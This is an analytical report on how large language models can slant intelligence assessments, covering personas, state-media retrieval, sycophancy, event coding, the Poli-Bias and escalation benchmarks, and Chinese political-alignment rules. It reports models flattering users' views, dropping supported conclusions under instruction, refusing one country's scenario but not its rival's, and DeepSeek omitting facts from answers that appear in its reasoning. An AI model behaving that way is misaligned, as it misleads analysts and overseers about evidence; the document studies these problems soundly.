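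Operators often begin a prompt by assigning the model a persona, such as an experienced military analyst. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, including a historian of Turkish journalism and a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Each model played these people and responded to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, which scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic scale and a social scale.

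Most answers stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart, but the personas spread them out. The four smaller models' answers covered 14% to 35% of the chart, and the three larger models' answers covered 37% to 49%. Personas with a shared theme, such as business or the environment, tended to shift a model's answers in the same direction, even though the researchers had given the personas no political label.

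Bernardelle and colleagues then added a political label. "Right-authoritarian" moved Llama 3.1 70B 4.7 points to the right on the economic scale and 7.2 points towards authority on the social one. "Left-libertarian" moved it only 1.0 points to the left and 1.9 points away from authority, perhaps because it was already in the left-libertarian quadrant. Three of the smaller models moved to the right on economics when given the "left-libertarian" label, and Qwen2.5 7B moved by 2.8 points.

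A persona based on an occupation or institution could bring political assumptions with it, so that a "counter-terrorism officer" and a "regional scholar" weigh the same reports differently. This risk is more realistic than an explicit label such as "right-authoritarian", which an intelligence service is unlikely to put in a prompt. Bernardelle and colleagues used only a questionnaire, so their results don't show how far a persona would shift a written assessment. Rewording their instructions alone moved a model's average position by 0.3 to 1.6 points, so small differences between personas may mean little.

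### Retrieved documents

A model's training data soon goes out of date and contains no classified reports, so intelligence services need to supply documents when an analyst asks a question. In retrieval, software converts each document and the question into lists of numbers, picks the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the prompt. This method favors documents that are similar to the question in subject and wording, and does not check whether a document is true or whether the selection is balanced.

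Li and colleagues, who traced state media in training data, also tested its effect in retrieval. They gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Command-R 35B and Llama 3.1 8B) 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. The models had to choose which claimant country each territory belonged to, and they answered the same question in several languages.

The researchers varied the documents in two ways. They used state media either in English, which governments mostly aim at foreigners, or in the country's own language. In some runs they matched the documents to the language of the question, so that a question in Russian brought up only Russian outlets, and in others they pooled the outlets of all the claimants. For comparison, they also ran the models with Wikipedia articles and with no documents.

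To measure geopolitical bias, they compared how often the answers agreed with Wikipedia in different languages:

Δ = (*C* − *N*) / *N*

*C* is the rate of agreement when the question is in the language of the country that controls the territory, and *N* is the average rate for the other claimants' languages. If the answers agree with Wikipedia 80% of the time in the controlling country's language and 40% in the others, Δ is 100%.

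Bias was greatest when the models were given only one country's English-language state media with each question. For Llama and Command-R, Δ exceeded 100%, so the answers agreed with Wikipedia more than twice as often in the controlling country's language as in the others. The same country's media in its own language had a weaker effect. Li and colleagues suggest that governments may put more contentious material into media aimed at foreigners, or that models may absorb a slant more easily from English text. Both explanations may be true.

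The result matters for services that work in English. An analyst who wants to know Moscow's position can search the English reports of the state agency TASS without a translator. But Russia writes those reports for foreign readers, and the experiment suggests that they influence a model more than the domestic versions do.

Pooling the claimants' media made every model's answers more consistent between languages, for both kinds of media, and Δ fell. But these answers also agreed with Wikipedia least often. An intelligence service might take matching answers in Russian, Ukrainian and English as a sign of accuracy, even though the model could be making the same mistake in all three languages.

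By the same standard, state media as a whole made the English answers less accurate in eight of 16 combinations of model and documents, made them more accurate in two, and had little effect in six. Wikipedia articles improved accuracy in seven of eight. This comparison favours Wikipedia because it also supplied the correct answers, and on a disputed territory a different answer is not always an error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their models are old and that newer ones need testing. The matched condition is also an extreme case, because few analysts would deliberately search only one government's media. An analyst could do so by accident in a language such as Uyghur or Belarusian, where state outlets supply much of the available text.

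Retrieved text can slant a model's answer even when the text is scholarly in form. For *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (2026), Salari, Delfino and colleagues collected 1,117 academic articles on COVID-19. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, and others followed accepted science. The researchers statistically analyzed word pairs to sort the articles into opposing kinds of discourse, then picked 30 strong examples and had four models answer questions with and without them.

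The researchers scored how closely the answers resembled the example articles in meaning, where 1 is identical. For articles endorsing disputed treatments, the average score rose from 0.80 without the articles to 0.87 with them. For articles that used impressive-looking statistics to support hydroxychloroquine, it rose from 0.80 to 0.88. For articles about research ethics, it stayed at 0.78.

These scores are weak evidence that the models adopted the articles' opinions. The prompt restricted the models to the retrieved text, so some increase was almost inevitable. The score also measures resemblance, and an answer that carefully refuted an article's claim about hydroxychloroquine could still resemble that article.

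The instructions produced a clearer change in stated opinion. In one example without retrieval, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that trials did not support treating COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine and the antibiotic azithromycin. When the researchers described the viewpoint they wanted and told Gemini to reflect it, Gemini wrote that the combination had "shown promise". These two answers show one model abandoning a well-supported conclusion because of its instructions, but they cannot show how common this is.

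### The analyst's own view

Analysts can also slant a model's answers by revealing what they think, because the model may tend to agree with what its user appears to believe. This behavior, called sycophancy, can come from preference training, which can turn raters' modest preference for answers that agree with them into a strong tendency in the model.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a fleet is preparing to attack, and asks a model, "Don't these movements point to an attack?" The analyst expects the model to behave like a good colleague, who would say yes in 90% of cases where an attack was coming and 30% of cases where it was not. The rule for updating a probability is:

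new odds = old odds × *P*(yes if attack) / *P*(yes if no attack)

The old odds of an attack are 60 to 40, or 1.5. If the model answers yes, the new odds are 1.5 × 0.9/0.3, or 4.5, which is a probability of 82%. Now suppose the model is sycophantic and answers yes to this question 80% of the time when no attack is coming, instead of 30%. The correct new odds are 1.5 × 0.9/0.8, or about 1.7, which is a probability of 63%. Most of the apparent confirmation was the model repeating the analyst's own opinion. In the terms of Directive 203, the analyst would write "very likely" when the evidence supports only "likely".

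The wording of a leading question can also affect retrieval. A question about Crimea's "reunification" with Russia will probably match Russian state media more closely than a question about its "annexation". The model could then support the analyst's assumption with real documents, which makes its agreement with the analyst look better founded than it is.

Sycophancy produces a systematic slant when users share a view, or when they all know which answer their leaders want. If half of a service's analysts expect an attack and half expect an exercise, the model will push their reports in opposite directions. The National Intelligence Council answered no to the White House's question about Venezuela. A policymaker who put the same question to a sycophantic model might have got a yes within seconds, with no analyst to object.

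Military researchers and officials have started to discuss the problem. The Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* introduces a paper by Jonathan Kwik on sycophantic military AI assistants and mentions DefGPT, a version of ChatGPT that the Dutch army is developing for wartime use. Kwik proposes better model design and better training for users.

PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published a similar warning on 9 June 2026. According to Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, the article called sycophancy a "severe threat" and far more dangerous in military use than in daily life. It attributed the problem to how developers train models and the feedback they collect from people. The article argued that a model that caters to a commander's preferences can endorse a choice the commander has already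 made by distorting the assessment and ignoring the alternatives. It named command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming as areas at risk, and warned of strategic miscalculation and unnecessary losses.

Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* reports that the PLA has probably already bought generative AI for intelligence work, so it has practical reasons for concern. The warning in an official newspaper shows that people in the Chinese military see a risk in models that produce the answers commanders want, a fault that American critics of politicisation have long found in human analysts. It is not evidence that PLA models have misled anyone.

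### What a reviewer could detect

Suppose an outside reviewer receives only the finished assessment of the collision between country A's coast guard ship and country B's fishing boat. Slant from retrieved documents is the easiest to detect, because Directive 203 requires analysts to describe their sources and the reviewer can see whether most of them come from A's government. But the reviewer will not notice that the radar track is missing without knowing that it exists, and an analyst may have added sources that the model never used.

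Slant from a crude system prompt would also be easy to notice. Users noticed Grok's statements about South Africa because they were irrelevant, and a reviewer would notice a stray political paragraph in a report on a collision. But if the prompt told the model to call A's voyages "patrols", the reviewer might object to the word without being able to tell whether it came from the system prompt, a retrieved article or the model's training. If the prompt told the model to ignore B's newspapers, the reviewer would see a short list of sources but not know why it was short.

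An assessment usually doesn't show which language, format or persona was used to question the model. An assessment in English looks the same whether the analyst questioned the model in English or questioned it in Russian and translated the answer. A reviewer could notice a percentage that contradicts the arguments given with it, as Gemma's did. Lapa's answer about a "Nazi" government would be harder to catch, because its low figure was consistent with its respectful presentation of the Russian arguments.

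A leading question is the hardest source of slant to detect, because the analyst copies only the answer into the report. A reviewer would need the full record of the session to find the question, and could then ask the same model a neutral version of it with the same documents. Without that record, a note that the analyst and the model reached the same conclusion would look like a reason to trust the report.

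## How slant changes an intelligence assessment

Analysts can use a model at every step between the raw reports and the finished assessment, and slant at one step carries over into the next. Suppose country A begins a large military exercise near its border with country B, and an analyst in a third country has to judge whether the exercise is cover for an attack. Based on earlier exercises, the analyst starts with a probability of 25%.

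Three reports then arrive. Satellite pictures show field hospitals near the border, which the analyst considers twice as likely if A is planning an attack as if it is not. A's defence ministry has announced the exercise, which it would do either way. An intercepted order grants some troops leave for the coming weekend, which is half as likely if an attack is planned. These figures (2, 1 and 0.5) are likelihood ratios. The first and third cancel out and the second changes nothing, so the estimate stays at 25%, or "unlikely" in the vocabulary of Directive 203.

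Researchers have studied most of the steps in an intelligence assessment, but separately and in laboratory tasks that used news articles, public records of violence, invented legal cases and multiple-choice questions. No public study appears to have tested finished intelligence assessments for slant. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) lists systems set up for intelligence analysis among the things that still need testing. It is therefore unknown how much of the slant measured at each step would remain after an analyst's editing, or whether it would add up from one step to the next.

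### Selecting and reading the reports

The three reports may be what remains after a model has sorted several hundred. A model slanted against A could rank the field hospitals near the top and the leave order so low that the analyst never gets to it. The closest measured evidence comes from the retrieval experiments with state media, in which the choice of documents changed the models' answers about disputed territories.

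Even a fair model can only sort the reports it receives. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) describes data on political violence as the product of a supply chain of reporting, selection, extraction and coding. Rural violence is under-reported because it is expensive to cover, interests fewer readers and is vulnerable to state censorship. A model that ranks reports impartially will pass this gap on to the analyst.

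An analyst may also ask a model which way a source leans. When Zhang and colleagues had four models label news articles as left, centre or right, the models made different kinds of mistakes. Gemini was the most likely to label partisan articles as centrist. An analyst who relied on such labels could treat a partisan source as neutral.

*Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the text around a satellite image can change what a model reports seeing, even though the image itself contains no loaded words. The researchers asked 27 models whether satellite images showed buildings damaged by a disaster. The images came in pairs from 43 disasters, one taken before the event, when every building was intact, and one taken after it. The researchers varied one sentence, placed before the question, that named a place but did not mention a disaster.

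| Place named before the question | Intact scenes reported as damaged | Damaged scenes reported as damaged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 68.5% |
| The real place, known for a disaster | 12.6% | 72.7% |
| A place not known for a disaster | 2.5% | 54.5% |

Adding the disaster's date to the real place name raised the false alarm rate to 21.6%. Showing the models pictures from before and after the event roughly tripled the effect of the place name. When the models had to send one rescue team to one of two sites, they chose the undamaged site 10.6 percentage points more often if its name was linked to a disaster.

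Chen and colleagues trace the effect to what the models had learned about each disaster from text. This is not ideological slant, but the same mechanism could produce it. Even when the prompt named no place, the models inferred a location and reported more damage if that location was in a country affected by conflict. A model trained on a lot of text about A's past invasions might likewise mistake ordinary tents for field hospitals. This is a guess, because the experiment did not include military equipment.

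### Translating and summarising

The leave order is in A's language, and an English translation could say that troops are "released until Monday" or "dispersed until Monday." The first sounds harmless, but the second could mean that the troops are taking cover before a war. A slanted model could consistently choose the more alarming word, or the more reassuring one, when both are defensible.

There is little direct evidence on slant in translated reports, but there is some on how a verb can affect the way an event is later classified. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, changed single words and phrases in English descriptions of violence in Cameroon and Nigeria, then had models classify the events. Replacing the original verb with "engaged" changed the classification in three of six cases from Cameroon, compared with about 12% for neutral changes. Six cases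 is a very small sample, but if the effect is real, a translator's choice of verb could determine how a database records an event.

Summarising makes omission easy, because a summary has to leave something out. A summary of the three reports could mention the field hospitals and the announcement but skip the leave order.

Research on news summaries has found slant, but not always in the same direction. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open-weight models summarize groups of articles about the same event, with left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets in each group. The summaries gave too little space to centrist views and too much to partisan ones. Mid-sized models were generally fairer than the largest ones.

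Huang and colleagues also compared each summary's tone towards the most frequently named people and organisations with that of the original articles. None of the remedies they tried, including instructions to be fair and a second model that picked the fairest summary, fixed the differences in tone. A summary could therefore cover all three reports and still be more hostile to A's generals than the reports were.

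*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse pattern in nine models, whose summaries drifted towards the political centre. The two studies may disagree because of their methods. Both used automatic classifiers to label text as left, centre or right, and the classifiers may label the same text differently. Huang and colleagues also classified single sentences from summaries that combined several articles, so the individual sentences of a balanced summary that quoted both sides in turn would look partisan.

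Comparisons with human writers are mixed too. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested 27 models and found that their news summaries often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission, than summaries written by people. But *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that summaries can make the news less partisan. Differences between models can also be tiny. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Gemini's summaries leaned further right than the other models', but by no more than 0.005 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

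A model that tones down partisan wording can make an intelligence assessment worse by removing evidence. If country A's state newspaper threatens country B in violent language, the violence of the language is evidence about A's intentions, or at least about what A wants B to believe.

### Coding events

Intelligence services and researchers also turn written reports into database entries that record who did what to whom. This process, called event coding, lets analysts count incidents and look for trends. If soldiers from A and an armed group from B exchange fire and a villager dies, the coder has to record either a battle or an attack on civilians. Over fifty incidents, such choices can make one side look much more brutal than the other.

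Muki and Owolabi compared models' choices with those of ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world and checks each entry in several stages. They used 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon, half involving state forces such as the army or police and half non-state groups. Of the six models, four were small general ones and two had been fine-tuned by the researchers on about 81,000 African events from ACLED.

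The general models tended to label events as worse than they were. Google's Gemma 3 4B labelled 62 (18%) of the 339 battles in Cameroon as violence against civilians, but labelled none of the 362 real cases of violence against civilians as battles. Llama 3.2 3B made the first mistake 35 times and never made the second. The two fine-tuned models made seven such errors in total, with no clear tendency in either direction.

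Muki and Owolabi also report that every model was less likely to label an event as violence against civilians if it involved state forces. The gap was 36 percentage points for Llama in Nigeria. Even a perfect model would show a gap if non-state groups attack civilians more often, so the gap alone does not establish the bias in favour of states that they infer from it. Their results suggest that ACLED's records contain such a gap. The fine-tuned version of Llama agreed with ACLED on 97% of the Nigerian events and still had a gap of 32 points. Each group contained 500 events, so the model's 30 or so errors could account for at most 6 of those points, and at least 26 must come from ACLED's classifications.

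Error rates are a better measure because they compare only events that ACLED classified in the same way. In Nigeria, Mistral 7B missed violence against civilians 22.5 percentage points more often when the event involved state forces. Llama wrongly applied that label to non-state groups 17.7 points more often than to state forces. Both errors favour the state. In Cameroon, one fine-tuned model erred in the opposite direction, wrongly applying the label to state forces 8.4 points more often than to non-state groups.

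Loaded phrases also changed the results. In Nigeria, adding "unprovoked" to a description changed the classification in 21% of 114 cases, and adding "using excessive force" changed it in 19%, compared with about 4% for neutral changes. The same phrases had no significant effect in Cameroon. Not every change is a mistake, since a human coder might also reconsider an event after reading that an attack was unprovoked. But if B's newspapers call every action by A "unprovoked" and A's newspapers never use the word, a model that reads both will code similar events differently.

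Adding worked examples to the prompt did not reliably correct the bias. For Cameroon, five examples removed Llama's tendency to code battles as attacks on civilians. But for OLMo 2, going from three to five examples increased the imbalance between the two kinds of error from 1.6 to 10.4 points. Fine-tuning worked better, but the researchers graded the fine-tuned models against ACLED, the source of their training examples, so the test cannot detect slant in ACLED itself.

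### Explaining the exercise

Once the facts are in order, the analyst looks for explanations. A's exercise could be routine training, a warning to B, a show of strength for voters at home, or cover for an attack. A slanted model might leave out one of these explanations, or describe the exercise as a response to something B did. The analyst would then weigh the evidence carefully, but against the wrong set of explanations.

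Models can give very different accounts of the same dispute. For *The World According to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Ülgen (2025) gave five models ten contentious prompts about world politics and told them to take a firm position. Asked in English about Russia's concerns over NATO's enlargement, Alibaba's Qwen answered that they were "not entirely valid" and that countries may choose their own alliances. Asked in Chinese, it called the concerns "reasonable" and cited past invasions of Russia from the West. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, accused NATO of breaking a promise not to expand.

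The Western models' answers also differed from one another. Mistral's model produced an argument that NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo was compatible with international law, while the answer from Meta's Llama condemned it as unlawful. An analyst who asks one model for the background to a crisis may therefore get one side's history of it, although a study that read the answers to ten prompts cannot establish how common such differences are.

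### Assigning blame: the Poli-Bias study

Suppose shots are fired during the exercise and the analyst has to say who is responsible. Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the act or on the countries involved by swapping the countries and changing nothing else. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) did this with 61 invented cases of war crimes, crimes against humanity, genocide, aggression and violations of maritime law.

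In one version of a case set in 2028, Russian forces bomb an apartment building to kill a single suspected militant, and 106 Ukrainian civilians die. In the other, Ukrainian forces drop the bomb and the dead are Russian. The model has to classify the act under international law, rate its severity from 1 to 10, defend the attacker, or argue the victim's side. Knowledge about Russia and Ukraine might help a model estimate which event is more likely, but it should not change the legal analysis of an event that the prompt describes in full.

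Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared the two answers and scored each of five kinds of bias from 0 to 3. Framing bias uses loaded words for one country and neutral words for the other. Severity bias makes the same harm sound more serious or more certain in one answer. Argumentation bias gives one side more or deeper arguments, and normative bias applies different legal standards. Attribution bias assigns responsibility differently, for example by writing that one country's forces "committed" violations but that the other's violations "occurred". The five scores are added to give a total from 0 to 15.

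Two long answers will always differ somewhat, so the researchers compared 16 pairs of rivals, such as Russia and Ukraine or China and Taiwan, with 16 control pairs. Half of the control pairs were real countries without a recent conflict, such as France and Germany, and half were fictional. Seven open-weight models answered 800 pairs of prompts each, or 5,600 pairs in all.

| Model | Developer's region | Rivals | Controls | Difference | Rivals, without rejected premises |
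|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | US | 2.95 | 2.45 | 0.50 | 2.95 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | US | 2.87 | 2.23 | 0.64 | 2.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | US | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 | 4.52 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | Europe | 3.78 | 2.90 | 0.88 | 3.75 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | China | 4.95 | 3.63 | 1.32 | 4.87 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | China | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 | 3.11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | China | 4.96 | 2.85 | 2.11 | 3.27 |

Every model treated rivals less evenly than the control pairs, but the average difference was only about 1.1 points out of 15. Most of each score reflects ordinary inconsistency. For the rival pairs, swapping the countries produced an average score of 3.78, while rewording only the prompt's opening line in the same cases still produced 2.54.

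The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which a model rejected the story, for instance by objecting that the events had never happened. Qwen3.5-122B did this for only one of the two countries in 22% of the rival pairs, and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 14%. Abboud and colleagues suggest that a model may find an attack by one country plausible and the reverse implausible. Telling the models to accept the stated facts reduced the unevenness of both Qwen models. In an assessment, a one-sided refusal would still do damage, because the analyst would get a full legal analysis when one country attacks and only an objection when the other does.

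Framing, attribution and severity bias increased most between controls and rivals, by 0.31, 0.25 and 0.24 points on the three-point scale. Argumentation bias had the highest scores, but they were nearly as high for the control pairs. The models' own severity ratings differed between the two versions by an average of 0.37 points out of 10 for rivals and 0.22 for controls. This gap is small, but most ratings were close to 10, which left little room for a difference.

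The judge also recorded which country each pair favoured. When the direction was clear, pairs favoured Israel over Iran 89% of the time, South Korea over North Korea 89%, Ukraine over Russia 86%, and the United States over China 76%. These figures combine all seven models, three of which are Chinese. The two Qwen models were especially uneven in cases involving China.

Some of this direction may come from the judge, Claude. When the researchers hid the countries' names from it in a smaller sample, the share favouring Israel over Iran fell from 87% to 64%, and the share favouring South Korea over North Korea from 84% to 65%. The total scores hardly changed, so the finding that models treat rivals unevenly is firmer than the finding about which side they favour. Claude also agreed with two human annotators less than they agreed with each other, though the gap was small for pairs chosen at random.

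### Probability and wording

Once the reports are selected, translated and summarised, the analyst can estimate the probability that A's exercise hides an attack. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, as in the example of the leading question.

A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. The table shows what happens if the model drops the leave order from its summary, inflates each ratio by half, or does both.

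| What the model does | Odds of an attack | Probability | Term in Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three reports correctly | 0.33 × 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.33 | 25% | unlikely |
| Drops the leave order | 0.33 × 2 × 1 = 0.67 | 40% | unlikely |
| Inflates each ratio by 1.5 | 0.33 × 3 × 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.13 | 53% | roughly even chance |
| Does both | 0.33 × 3 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 60% | likely |

These assessments need not contain a false sentence. To inflate the ratios, the model could write that the field hospitals "strongly suggest" preparation for casualties, that the public announcement "could serve as cover", and that the leave order "may be a deception". Each remark is defensible, and a reviewer who checked it against the source might let it stand, but together they raise the estimated probability of an attack from unlikely to about even.

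Dropping the leave order raises the estimate by 15 points, but the wording stays "unlikely" because that term covers 20% to 45%. A policymaker who reads only the word would not notice the change. The analyst might be even less likely to notice, having never seen the missing report.

The effect of a constant slant grows with the number of reports. If a model inflates the likelihood ratio of each of *n* independent reports by a factor *k*, it multiplies the final odds by *kⁿ*. A factor of 1.1 is too small for anyone to spot in a single report. If the true ratios cancel out, so that an estimate of 25% should stay at 25%, this factor raises it to 31% over three reports and to 46%, a "roughly even chance", over ten.

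The factors of 1.5 and 1.1 are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic. None of the studies described here measured how a model weighs real intelligence reports. The closest evidence on wording is the Poli-Bias severity score, which covers hedging. If a model writes that one country's attack "constitutes" a war crime but that the other's identical attack "may constitute" one, it has changed the strength of its judgement without changing a fact. The closest evidence on expectations comes from the satellite experiment. Models given the place and date of a disaster but no picture expected damage 80% of the time. A picture of intact buildings lowered this to 24%, so clear evidence mostly but not fully corrected the expectation.

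### From assessment to advice

Directive 203 forbids analysts from shaping an assessment to advocate a policy, but a commander or minister can ask a model what to do about A's exercise. Several studies have tested this kind of advice. Giving advice is a different task from intelligence analysis, but a model that recommends force more readily in one region or for one country might also judge threats there differently.

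Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated air wars with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country per turn from a list of 30. The list included diplomacy and strikes on military targets, "dual-use" targets such as railways and power stations, and civilian targets such as hospitals. The crisis was identical each time except for its location, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

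Llama attacked at least one civilian target in about two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. Deliberate attacks on civilian targets violate the laws of war. The average expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

Location mattered much less. The number of civilian strikes did not differ significantly between regions. But compared with the South China Sea, Gemini attacked dual-use targets 1.8 times as often in the Middle East, and Llama attacked them about 1.5 times as often in Eastern Europe. The study ran only ten simulations for each model in each region, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. Drinkall also acknowledges that offering so many kinds of attack may have encouraged the models to attack. Because the countries had no names, the results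 don't show whether a model would treat China differently from Britain.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI have studied that question using real countries. For the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Substituting different countries produced 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible responses. For example, the project's website, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, reports that when the choice was between escalating and not escalating, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a Llama 3.1 model about 45%.

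The advice also depended on the country receiving it. According to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models in the expanded test recommended more escalation when advising the United States, Britain and France than when advising China and Russia. It is hard to say whom this favours, because a model may have learned to see Western countries as aggressive or to see their use of force as more legitimate. The version published in May 2026, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), added DeepSeek V3 and again found country-specific differences in every model.

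The newest results, from August 2026, concern nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and tested eight more recent models on them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons 31% of the time when advising North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed states. In the earlier benchmark, the United States was among the countries that models most often advised to escalate. A model's recommendations for a country in one kind of crisis are therefore a poor guide to its recommendations in another.

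Jensen and colleagues do not call these differences bias. Pakistan's real doctrine includes the threat of early nuclear use, so advice that follows it may be accurate, and there is no neutral answer to compare the models with. In a smaller test, a quarter of the models' responses on behalf of China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. An analyst predicting China's behaviour would want a model to take that policy into account.

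The answers were also unstable. Each model answered every question five times, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Much of this variation is random error, and averaging thousands of answers still reveals the differences between countries. But an official who asks only once may get an answer that the model would not repeat.

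The August paper also corrects early results that CSIS published in May, before President Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warned that DeepSeek had recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10% of the time, and that DeepSeek and Qwen were the most likely to advise countries to acquire them. In the August results, every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of the escalation responses, and almost all answers opposed acquiring nuclear weapons. The eight models differed significantly as a group on that question, but no two differed significantly from each other. DeepSeek still recommended nuclear threats about 20% of the time. GLM and DeepSeek chose nuclear options most often and Baidu's ERNIE least often. All three are Chinese, so Jensen and colleagues do not attribute the differences to the developers' country.

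## Party doctrine as a requirement: Chinese models and military intelligence

American companies write their own rules for how a model should handle politics, but in China the government sets political requirements for the generative models that companies offer to the public. Researchers and contractors working for the PLA have built intelligence tools on several of these models, so the requirements could affect military assessments even if they do not legally apply to the military's tools.

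### What the rules require of public models

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* explains that China has no single AI law, so developers must follow various regulations and standards. The main regulation, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023, available in English from AGORA), took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's list of twelve official ideals, such as patriotism and harmony. It bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. It also bans promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, which many other governments restrict.

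Article 7 requires developers to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. The regulation does not specify what a developer should do when an accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

Companies whose services could sway public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), a study by the Slovak think tank CEIAS.

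A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 makes these duties more specific by naming 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, and the rest include breaches of copyright and privacy. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu among the organisations that helped draft the standard.

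| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Choosing data | Sample each source before and after collection, and reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Preparing data | Filter everything that remains |
| Training | Treat safety as one of the main measures of a good answer |
| Testing answers | Keep at least 2,000 test questions; at least 90% of sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks |
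| Testing refusals | Keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer |
| Keyword list | Keep at least 10,000 entries and update them every week |

At least 50 test questions must cover each of the eight core-values risks, for a total of at least 400 of the 2,000. The questions that a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A developer therefore cannot comply by making the model refuse to discuss China, and has to train it to give acceptable answers.

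The sizes of the question banks and keyword list come from an appendix of reference methods, but CEIAS reports that companies need the 2,000 questions to win approval. CEIAS also reports that a model may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of harmless questions. Companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a model could pass and still refuse many reasonable questions on subjects close to forbidden ones.

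It is unclear how strictly officials apply these requirements. CSET doubts that the tougher measures are enforceable in such a competitive industry. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement of AI rules intensified in 2026, but attributes this to new labelling requirements for AI-generated content and to sector-specific rules.

### Whether the rules bind the military

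Article 2 limits the regulation to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, research institutions and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. Neither the regulation nor the standard mentions the armed forces. On a plain reading, an intelligence tool on a closed PLA network falls outside both.

The rules can still affect such a tool through its underlying model. A contractor who builds on Alibaba's Qwen or a DeepSeek model is using a model that its developer also had to make acceptable for public use. How much of that political training the contractor's tool inherits depends on where the developer put it.

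### How developers build compliance in

The standard first requires developers to filter their training data by source. If a checker judges that 600 of the 10,000 articles on a Taiwanese news site undermine China's national unity, that 6% share exceeds the limit, and the developer must leave out the whole site, including the other 9,400 articles about baseball, typhoons and local politics. A party newspaper would easily pass the same check. Developers who use foreign data must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard doesn't give a ratio.

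Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of approved answers and refusals. This changes the model's parameters, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model also gets the effects of this training. Finally, the company running a service uses keywords and classifiers (small models that sort text into categories) to check what users type. These filters are separate from the model, so a contractor who downloads the parameters does not get them.

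The standard applies the 90% pass rate to the model's output before any other processing. A developer therefore has to build most of the compliance into the model itself, even if the company would prefer to rely on filters, which are cheap and easy to update.

The R1dacted study, which CEIAS summarises, found censorship in copies of DeepSeek-R1 that the researchers ran on their own machines, away from the company's filters. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara found that sensitive facts appeared in the reasoning a DeepSeek model writes before it answers, but were missing or reworded in the answer itself. Evidently, data filtering had not kept those facts out of the model, and later training had taught it to leave them out of its answers.

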